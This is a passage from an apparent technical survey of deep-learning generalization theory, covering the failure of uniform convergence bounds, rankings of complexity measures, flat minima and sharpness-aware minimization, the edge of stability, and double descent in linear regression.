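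A uniform convergence bound must account for such sets because it must hold on all but a share δ of samples. Nagarajan and Kolter used the smallest useful class, which contains only the classifiers that this training method produces on the remaining samples. But the same samples must be discarded for all classifiers. Discarding a share δ breaks up at most a share 2δ of the mirror-image pairs, so if δ is at most 1/4, at least half the pairs survive. For each surviving pair, the class contains a classifier trained on one sample that misclassifies every point in the other (an error of 1), although its test error is near 0.

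By the theorem, for any ε above zero, if D is large enough, the true generalization gap is at most ε while the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. Zhang and colleagues had shown that uniform convergence fails when applied to everything a network could represent. The theorem shows that applying it only to the functions training actually finds does not fix this. It also covers bounds that give each function its own value, so ordering functions from simple to complex does not avoid the problem.

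The example also reproduces the MNIST result. The weights have length 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. Dividing the linear bound BR/√m by the margin gives about 0.94 for every m, so more data does not improve the bound.

### Two spheres

The linear example has noise dimensions by design and uses an unusually simple training method. To see whether ordinary training has the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter used SGD to train a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points m increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.5.

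They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the old one, because the points on each sphere are uniformly spread. The network got all of it wrong, even with 60,000 points. Plots of two-dimensional slices show that near a training point, the boundary between the classes bulges outward far enough to take in the nearest point on the other sphere, so the network misclassifies that point. Around random new points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should.

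Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that this is typical of large networks. In their view, SGD finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which is why the network generalizes, but has many small irregularities around the training points, which is why uniform convergence fails. They measured the sphere result on trained networks, and they have proofs only for the linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with an unusual activation function and frozen hidden weights. Their results also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

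### The one-sided reply

The theorem concerns *two-sided* bounds, which limit the difference between test and training error in both directions. A guarantee about new data only has to show that the test error is not much higher than the training error. The classifier in the construction has the opposite gap, with a low test error and a high error on the reversed sample. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call this "not a particularly concerning failure mode".

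Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they know of no easy way to get such a bound from existing techniques. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually write in one-sided form, have the same problem when converted into bounds for a single network. In the linear example, one standard version of these converted bounds can't fall below about 0.22.

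Zhou and colleagues show that a one-sided bound always exists if the training method works. The bound covers only the networks that the method typically produces. These all have low test error, so for each of them the test error minus the error on any sample is also low. But deriving the bound this way assumes the low test error that the bound was supposed to explain. A useful one-sided bound has to come from some other property of the networks.

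They found such a property for one linear problem. The task is to predict a number from a few useful features and a vast number of junk ones, when the labels contain noise of variance σ². Among all the solutions that fit the training data exactly, the one with the smallest weights is known to approach the lowest possible error, σ². No two-sided bound can show this. In the simplest case there are only junk features, and flipping their signs makes the solution predict −y where the label is y. Its mean squared error on the flipped sample is then 4σ², so a two-sided bound has to be at least 4σ² − σ² = 3σ². A uniform bound does give the right answer if it covers only predictors that have both small weights and zero training error, but neither condition is enough alone.

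Later work widened this result. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proved a general version for linear models with Gaussian data. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) studied models that reweight a fixed set of random features. As the number of features grew, the usual bound over all functions with small weights became useless, but the bound over only those that fit the data exactly stayed within a constant of the true error. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) instead bounded the error of a simpler stand-in that closely mimics the original training method.

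These replies narrow the negative result but do not restore the original programme. With a carefully chosen function class, uniform convergence can explain why some linear models that interpolate their training data still generalize. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* left the extension to deep networks as an open challenge. The spectral bound remains a valid theorem, but the explanation based on it, that more data and better training lead to networks of lower spectral complexity, has been refuted for ordinary small-batch training.

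### Ranking the candidates

Nagarajan and Kolter tested a few bounds, while *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set covered every combination of seven training choices with three options each (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer), giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its loss reached the same low value, then checked whether networks with a higher complexity score had a larger generalization gap.

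Each measure's score ranges from +1, if it ranked the networks exactly by their generalization gaps, to −1, if it ranked them in reverse. The overall score can mislead, because a measure that detected only depth would get 0.362. So the study also computed a controlled score, which compares networks that differ in only one training choice and averages over the seven choices. The depth detector gets 0.11 on the controlled score.

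| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| True gap plus slight noise, for comparison | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. The spectral bound ranked networks the wrong way round for all seven choices, most strongly for depth, so reversing its ranking would have given a fair prediction. Measures of sharpness, which the next section covers, performed best.

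Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory should hold under all the conditions it covers, and that an average can hide conditions in which it always fails. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and compared pairs that differed in only one respect: learning rate, depth, width, dataset or number of training examples. They tested 24 measures in 1.6 million such comparisons, after discarding pairs whose difference in generalization gap was too small to tell from chance.

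Each of the 24 measures had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap. Most did well when only the amount of training data changed, though some based on Frobenius norms grew with more data in small, shallow networks. When depth changed, most measures failed in most conditions. Width was hard to test because it barely affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 conditions passed the noise filter.

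Judging a theory by a single failure is a severe standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues grant that no theory can hold up under every possible change. In their example of a support vector machine, the length of the weight vector can give a valid bound on the error, but rescaling the vector after training changes its length without changing any predictions. Because the length is a by-product of how training and data interact, it can track the error under some conditions and not others.

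Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a common defect. In their terms, a measure is fragile if a small change in training hardly affects the network's performance but greatly changes the measure. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and varied one thing at a time:

- **Optimizer and learning rate.** With SGD, the path norm began near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 50,000 examples. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought it back to between 10^5 and 10^6, from where it fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed.
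- **Training time.** After the network had fitted every training example, the path norm slowly fell with SGD and kept climbing with Adam.
- **Label noise.** As the share of wrong labels rose, the path norm moved one way at one learning rate and the opposite way at a learning rate ten times lower.
- **Dataset.** A leading PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

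They also proved that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights in one grow enormously. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then assign different values to two networks that compute the same function.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should depend on the optimizer, because optimizers influence which function a network learns. They agree, but reply that a good measure should change if and only if the network's predictions change. Stability alone is not enough, since the most stable measures in their tests were based on the number of parameters, and these measures are stable because they don't depend on training.

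### What the pointwise bounds of 2026 improve

Li and Xu also propose replacing products of norms, using May 2026 bounds that depend on how many directions each layer's representations use. Their measure, the Riemannian Dimension, is a sum of logarithms. Replacing each log x with the larger quantity x gives an older kind of bound that contains a product of spectral norms. Li and Xu can therefore show that their bound is never much worse than the older one and is sometimes exponentially smaller.

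Their results for fully connected networks on MNIST show the improvement and its limits:

| Width of hidden layers | Generalization gap | Spectral measure | VC-based measure | Riemannian Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.05 points | 3.1 × 10^15 | 9.3 × 10^8 | 6.4 × 10^7 |
| 4,096 | 2.10 points | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^7 |

The new measure is far smaller than the others. But the generalization gap hardly changed with width, so we can't tell from these networks whether the measure predicts it. The residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 are a better test. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points and the measure fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, though it rose at 32 layers.

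The values are still too large for a guarantee. The bound grows with the square root of the measure divided by the number of training examples, which is about 2,800 percent for the widest MNIST network and about 720 percent for the 110-layer network, before any constants. Li and Xu used products of spectral norms as a stand-in for how strongly each layer amplifies changes, and they expect sharper estimates to bring the numbers down. Their experiments vary width, depth and training time, but they don't vary the number of training examples, which is the test that the spectral bounds failed in 2019.

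## Flat minima

Sharpness, which did best in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. The explanation of generalization based on sharpness makes two independent claims. The first is that flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, generalize better than sharp ones, and the second is that SGD tends to end up in flat minima.

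### Describing a network in fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the idea in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a 1994 conference paper. Their journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings in which the error stays about the same.

One argument that flat minima generalize better relies on the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the model that takes the fewest bits to describe should generalize best. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If any value within 0.25 of the best one works, four values cover the whole range, and two bits specify the weight. If the value has to be within 0.001, covering the range takes a thousand values, or about ten bits. The description length of the network is the total number of bits for all its weights, and it is shorter at a flat minimum because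 the weights there need less precision.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote an algorithm that minimized the training error plus a penalty proportional to this number of bits. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy points to tell whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. No method could misclassify fewer than 9.27 percent of new points. Ten networks trained the ordinary way did 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points worse than that, and ten trained with the new algorithm did at most 0.25 points worse. The new algorithm also shut down all but one hidden unit, and the task needs only one.

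These networks were tiny. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's theoretical justification also relies on an assumption that later became important, that the best solutions for the true relation, as opposed to the training sample, are not sharp.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Researchers usually measure sharpness with the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Moving a short distance ε from a minimum in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½λε², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Some researchers instead use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which reflects the average curvature across directions.

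Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) to explain why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. Engineers wanted larger batches because they can split a large batch across many machines. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10 percent of the training set. They used the Adam optimizer, repeated each run from five random starting points, and trained until the loss stopped improving.

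"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" measured sharpness without the Hessian, which took too much computation. It instead searched for the highest training loss in a small box around each solution, where each weight w could move by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The sharpness score is the rise in loss from the solution to that highest point, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

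| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
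| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98 percent in every case. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the resulting random errors can push the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. The shallow CIFAR-10 network began to lose test accuracy at batch sizes of about 500.

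In the experiment, sharpness and test error rise together as the batch grows, but this doesn't establish what causes the higher error. Keskar and colleagues also tried remedies for large batches, including data augmentation, and these narrowed the gap in test accuracy even though the minima remained relatively sharp.

Batch size also changes the number of updates. One pass through 50,000 pictures takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) traced the generalization gap between small and large batches to the small number of updates, and closed it by adjusting that number. The survey also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 pictures and no loss of accuracy. The engineers started with a lower learning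 rate (the size of each step), then raised it in proportion to the batch size.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues removed sampling noise by training networks on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set in every step. They matched the test accuracy of SGD, but only after adding explicit regularization, part of which imitated an effect that theorists attribute to SGD. Sampling noise is therefore not necessary for generalization, but the bias it may produce could still be.

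### Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection. If the input to a ReLU is multiplied by 10, so is its output. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 therefore leaves the function unchanged, but changes the shape of the loss landscape around the weights.

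A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Its output is w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), and it is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1. With positive weights and squared error, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1.

| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input x | x | x |
| Curvature along w₁ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Curvature along w₂ | 2 | 200 |
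| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 4 | about 200 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.01 | 1 |

The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalize equally well, although one minimum is about 50 times as sharp as the other. In general, scaling the first layer by α and the second by 1/α divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature along the second's by α². Since α can be any positive number, every minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp.

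Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region doesn't avoid the problem. In the example, the minima form an endless curve, w₂ = 1/w₁. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero layers lies in a connected low-loss region of infinite volume, so all such minima are equally flat when measured by volume.

Dinh and colleagues also pointed out that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. A theorist can describe the same functions with different parameters, for instance by stretching the scale near one minimum, and so make that minimum flatter or sharper than its neighbours. They trace the contradiction to the fact that flatness depends on the choice of parameters, while the information-theoretic quantity behind the description-length argument does not.

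"Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets" (Dinh et al., 2017) refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalize badly, as long as sharpness is measured in the usual ways. It shows that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing the function the network computes. Training might never reach these rescaled minima, so the result does not contradict the observation that, among the minima training finds, those that generalize better tend to be flatter.

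### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

One repair is to let each weight move in proportion to its size. In the example, a 10 percent increase in w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 at both minima. This measure, called *adaptive sharpness*, is the same for any two networks that differ only by such rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons can still change some other repaired measures.

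Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in modern networks. They looked for a strong correlation and for a weaker pattern in which the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should have made prediction easier. They used the same rank correlation as Jiang and colleagues, but with test error in place of the generalization gap.

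- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** Test error varied from 21.8 to 37.2 percent across 56 networks, but sharpness could not separate the good ones from the bad. In one version of the measure, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.
- **BERT, a language model.** They compared 50 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On one set of unusual sentences the error ranged from about 45 to 95 percent, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.
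- **CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text.** Across 72 versions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did consistently worse on altered collections such as sketches.
- **Small networks on CIFAR-10.** Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones did have higher test error. When Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For vision transformers it was as low as −0.68.

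"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" found that sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, with higher rates leading to flatter minima. High learning rates often help when a network starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, they can destroy useful features the model already has, which would explain why the flatter CLIP models did worse on sketches.

Diagonal linear networks show why no single definition of sharpness can work for every problem. In these networks, each coefficient of a linear predictor is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The predictor (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2. But it is sharper in the worst case, because its largest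 coefficient is 1 rather than 0.5. The average-case measure suits problems where only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits problems where all of them do. Choosing between the measures therefore requires knowledge of the data, which flatness was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Minimizing sharpness on purpose

Foret and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), in a 2021 paper. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions whose whole neighbourhood has low loss, but it requires computing two gradients per step.

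SAM often improves test accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite evidence that it helps vision transformers on ImageNet in particular. But the gain can be small. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), a fully connected network reached 97.8 percent on MNIST with SAM and 97.7 percent without it.

If SAM works because flat minima generalize, it should fail wherever some of the flattest minima generalize badly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this prediction in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, so the rest are irrelevant. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained two-layer ReLU networks with SAM, one example at a time.

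Wen and colleagues proved that when the hidden units have no *bias* (a constant added before the ReLU), every flattest solution generalizes once the number of examples is somewhat larger than d. With d = 30 and 100 examples, SAM found a network that made no errors on new inputs.

Adding a bias changes the result, because a hidden unit can then recognize a single training example. Suppose a unit multiplies each of the 30 numbers by the matching number in one training example, adds up the products and subtracts 29. The total is 1 for that example. For any other input at least one number differs, so the total is −1 or less, and the ReLU turns it into zero. A network with 100 such units can store 100 examples and their labels and output zero for every other input. Wen and colleagues proved that a memorizing network of this kind can be as flat as any solution that fits the data, although it fails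 on all but about one in ten million of the possible inputs. An equally flat network that generalizes perfectly also exists, but in their experiments SAM did not find a network that generalized.

Wen and colleagues then added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed overall size. Some of the flattest solutions still generalized badly, but this time SAM found one that generalized well, though they had expected it to fail. Since the good and bad solutions were equally flat, something other than flatness must have led SAM to the good one, and they do not know what.

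### Volume and deliberately bad minima

Another version of the theory, the *volume hypothesis*, is that training finds minima that generalize because the low-loss regions around them take up far more of the weight space than the regions around minima that don't. With so many dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, a region that is 1 percent wider in every direction has about 10^7,100 times the volume.

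Fan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huang, Goldstein and colleagues deliberately created bad minima by training networks on the normal data plus extra examples with wrong labels. These networks still fitted the normal data but did badly on new examples. The low-loss regions around them were much smaller than those around ordinarily trained networks, which could explain why ordinary training doesn't find them. Other researchers guessed weights at random until they happened to fit small versions of MNIST. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones, which suggests that gradient descent was not essential there.

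Fan and colleagues tried the opposite experiment and added correctly labelled data. They trained one network on 60 MNIST pictures and another on all 60,000. To measure the low-loss region around each network, they moved its weights in 500 random directions until the loss on the 60 pictures passed 0.1. The network trained on all 60,000 had the smaller region, so it was the sharper solution, but its test accuracy was about 98 percent, compared with about 67 percent for the other.

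This supports the volume hypothesis as an explanation of which solutions training finds. With 60 pictures, training ends in a large region of mediocre solutions and misses a small region of good ones. As the dataset grows, both regions shrink, but the mediocre one shrinks faster. On MNIST, the width of the region that training found fell roughly as D^−0.18, where D is the number of examples, so a thousand times more data reduced it to about 28 percent of its original width.

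The same result counts against the claim that flatter minima generalize better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had assumed that the best solutions are not sharp, but the best ones here were sharp when measured on little data. Networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around like hours on a clock) gave another counterexample. They can fit the training data early but learn to predict new sums only much later, which researchers call *grokking*. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose greatly while the low-loss region shrank.

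Flatter minima had better test accuracy when Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size or switched to SAM. The claim that flatness goes with better test accuracy therefore holds only when comparing training methods on the same data, and the experiments on vision transformers show that it can fail even then.

The direction in which the weights can move farthest dominates Fan and colleagues' volume estimates. Rescaling layers can also affect the estimates, though they adjusted for the size of the weights. They argue that the differences in volume on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were too large for such errors to matter. For modular arithmetic, the differences were comparable to the noise. Singular learning theory, discussed later, also uses volume, but it focuses on how fast the region shrinks as the allowed loss falls rather than on how broad it is.

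### The edge of stability

The second claim, that training tends towards flat minima, has a more precise successor. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises at first, then levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues documented this pattern in 2021 and called the regime near 2/η the *edge of stability*. Simon and colleagues count the pattern among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

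Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is approximately ½λw², where w is the displacement from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so one step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. This brings the weight closer to the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.02, the threshold is 100. If λ is 99, each step multiplies w by −0.98, so the weight swings from one side of the minimum to the other and the swings shrink. If λ is 101, the factor is −1.02 and the swings grow.

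On a purely quadratic loss with curvature above the stability threshold, the swings in the weights would grow forever. In a real network the curvature varies, and the swings push the weights towards places where it is lower. Once the curvature falls below the threshold, the swings die down and the curvature starts to rise again. Damian and colleagues worked out this feedback in 2022. Theorists still lack a quantitative explanation of the initial rise for realistic networks.

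In the rescaling example, a learning rate of 0.05 gives a threshold of 40, so gradient descent can settle at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the sharpness is 4, but not at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, where it is about 200. This partly answers the rescaling objection, because training avoids the artificially sharp minimum. But the networks at both minima compute the same function, so avoiding the sharp one does not change the test error.

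In 2025, Cohen and colleagues extended the analysis to whole training runs. They split the weights' movement into fast oscillations and a smooth average, and showed that the average closely follows a *gradient flow* with a penalty on curvature. Gradient flow is the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The optimizer's settings determine the form and strength of the penalty. For several optimizers, the predicted paths closely match those of realistic networks when each step uses all the training data. For SGD with small batches, theorists have comparable results only in more specialized settings.

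The old claim that training prefers flat minima is now part of a theory of how training moves through the loss landscape. The theory predicts the path of the weights, but Simon and colleagues list the effect of that path on the finished network as an open problem. The experiments with SAM suggest that the effect depends on the architecture, since adding a bias to each hidden unit was enough to make some of the flattest solutions useless on new data.

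## Double descent and benign overfitting

Research on flat minima mostly compares different solutions for one network, while another line of work varies the size of the model. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained increasingly large models on the same data and plotted test error against the number of parameters. The error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model can only just fit the training data, then fell again as the models grew, usually to below the bottom of the U. They called this pattern *double descent*.

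### The peak in simple models

Belkin and colleagues' clearest case is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values, so that training sets only the output weights. Each hidden unit acts as a fixed random feature of the input. They fitted such models to 10,000 MNIST digits. With exactly 10,000 features, only one setting of the output weights fits the data, and the resulting classifier had no predictive ability. With more than 10,000, infinitely many settings fit, and they chose the one with the smallest weights. The test error then fell steadily as they added features, and a model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one.

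The overall size of the weights also peaked at the threshold and then fell. In a small example with ten data points, a model with 40 features needed weights of size 695 to fit them, while one with 4,000 features needed weights of size 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve. Belkin and colleagues infer that a larger model can represent more functions that fit the data, including smoother ones, and that preferring small weights selects the smoother ones. This helps when smooth functions suit the problem, as they seem to for handwritten digits.

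Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for two-layer networks trained with SGD, where the threshold was roughly the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, the threshold for ImageNet would be about a billion parameters. This looks too high for classification, since Inception V3 memorized nearly all the random ImageNet labels with about 24 million weights.

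### Model size, training time and data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the curve in modern architectures. They trained ResNets (deep image networks with shortcuts between layers), simpler five-layer convolutional networks, and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In many runs they added label noise. The curve appeared in three forms:

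- **Model size.** They varied the width of an 18-layer ResNet and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with 15 percent label noise. Test error peaked where the networks could barely fit the training labels, and fell again up to the standard width.
- **Training time.** In a large ResNet, test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks that only just reached zero training error showed the classical U, so for them it was better to stop early.
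- **Amount of data.** More examples take a larger model to fit, which moves the peak to the right. Some Transformers trained to translate German into English therefore did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000.

To cover all three, Nakkiran and colleagues define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches approximately zero training error. Longer training raises this number, and label noise lowers it. They hypothesize that raising it reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may increase test error when the two are close. They concede that the hypothesis is informal, since they set "approximately zero" at 10 percent by rule of thumb and do not know how wide the range is where test error may increase.

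Label noise makes the peak much larger. On CIFAR-10 without noise, ResNets showed only a plateau, which grew into a peak as the researchers added wrong labels. ResNets on CIFAR-100 and Transformers on translation had a peak even without noise. Nakkiran and colleagues think the peak depends on how badly the labels fit the model, so a deterministic rule too intricate for the network to learn should have the same effect as random errors.

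Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak, and the researchers found only one setting where the peak remained. Their explanation is that at the threshold effectively one function fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins it everywhere. Larger networks can fit the data with many functions, and SGD finds good ones. *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, says this happens "for reasons we don't yet understand".

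### Deriving the curve in linear regression

The peak also appears in linear regression, where theorists can calculate it. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) starts with n examples and p independent features of variance 1. Each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1. The learner chooses the weights that minimize the squared training error, or the smallest such weights if more than one set does. The error below is the average squared distance between the prediction and the noise-free label.

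One part of this error, the variance, comes from fitting the noise. With one example and one feature x, the estimated weight is the true weight plus noise/x, so if x is 0.1, the noise gets ten times larger. When there are more examples (n) than features (p), the extra examples average out the noise. For Gaussian features the variance is p/(n − p − 1), which grows sharply as p approaches n.

Past the threshold, adding features reduces the error from label noise. With one example and p features, the smallest weights that fit the label spread the noise over all p features. The noise then adds noise²/‖x‖² to the squared error, and ‖x‖² is about p. For n examples, the earlier formula applies with n and p swapped, giving n/(p − n − 1).

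The second part, the bias, comes from what the learner cannot see. Its weights are always a combination of the n training inputs, so they lie in an n-dimensional slice of a p-dimensional space. A random slice of this kind captures a share n/p of the squared length of the true weights and misses the rest. For large models and datasets with γ = p/n parameters per example, and true weights of squared length r², the total is:

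- γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1
- 1/(γ − 1) + r²(1 − 1/γ) when γ is above 1

The table uses r² = 4, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 4. The last column shows *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, with the strength of the penalty set to its best value.

| Parameters per example | Variance | Bias | Total error | Squared length of learned weights | Total error, best ridge penalty |
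|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 10.36 | 13.6 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 3.71 | 0.51 | 3.69 |

The simplest case reproduces the peak in error, but not the advantage of larger models. After the peak, the error falls to 3 at two parameters per example, then climbs back towards 4. The learned weights keep shrinking even as the error climbs, so here too smaller weights do not mean a better model. With the best ridge penalty there is no peak, and smaller models have lower error at every size.

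Hastie and colleagues also analysed assumptions under which larger models do better. If small models leave out features that matter, adding features can move the lowest error past the interpolation threshold. If all the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, each new one adds information about those quantities, and the error can keep falling as the model grows. In that case the best ridge penalty for very large models shrinks to zero. Whether double descent ends in a good model therefore depends on how the data relate to the features.

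### Why gradient descent finds the smallest weights

As Zhang and colleagues noted, SGD on a linear model finds small weights even when the objective has no penalty on their size. One training example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, shows why. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each gradient descent update is a multiple of the input, so weights that start at (0, 0) move along the direction (1, 2) and stop at (1, 2). The squared length of that solution is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

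The same argument works for any number of examples. Every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. Exactly one solution lies in that space. Every other solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and is therefore longer. This implicit bias depends on the starting point. If training begins at (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the input, it ends at (3, 1).

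The result also depends on how one writes the features. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. Degree 20 overfitted, much as in Isola's example, but degree 50 did better. They conclude that one can get a good model "for free", without searching for the right degree (here 5). But they built their polynomials from Legendre polynomials, a standard set whose members get smaller overall as the degree rises. The one of degree 1,000 is about 45 times smaller than the constant one, so it needs a much larger weight to contribute as much. A preference for small weights therefore becomes a preference for low degrees.

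The longer blog version of *Deep Double Descent* has a similar example. When a reader rescaled its feature blocks to equal size, the high-degree fit grossly overfitted the data. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the test and agreed that the choice of scaling matters. The fit of very high degree was still better than the one at the threshold, because it was a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes at the training points. The peak therefore remained, but the good fit past it had depended on how the features were scaled.

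The small-weight account is a conjecture for deep networks, whose features change during training. Belkin and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with it. Hastie and colleagues limit the link to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

### When fitting noise does no harm

Double descent concerns how error changes with model size. A model has the stronger property of *benign overfitting* if it fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which the solution with the smallest weights has this property.

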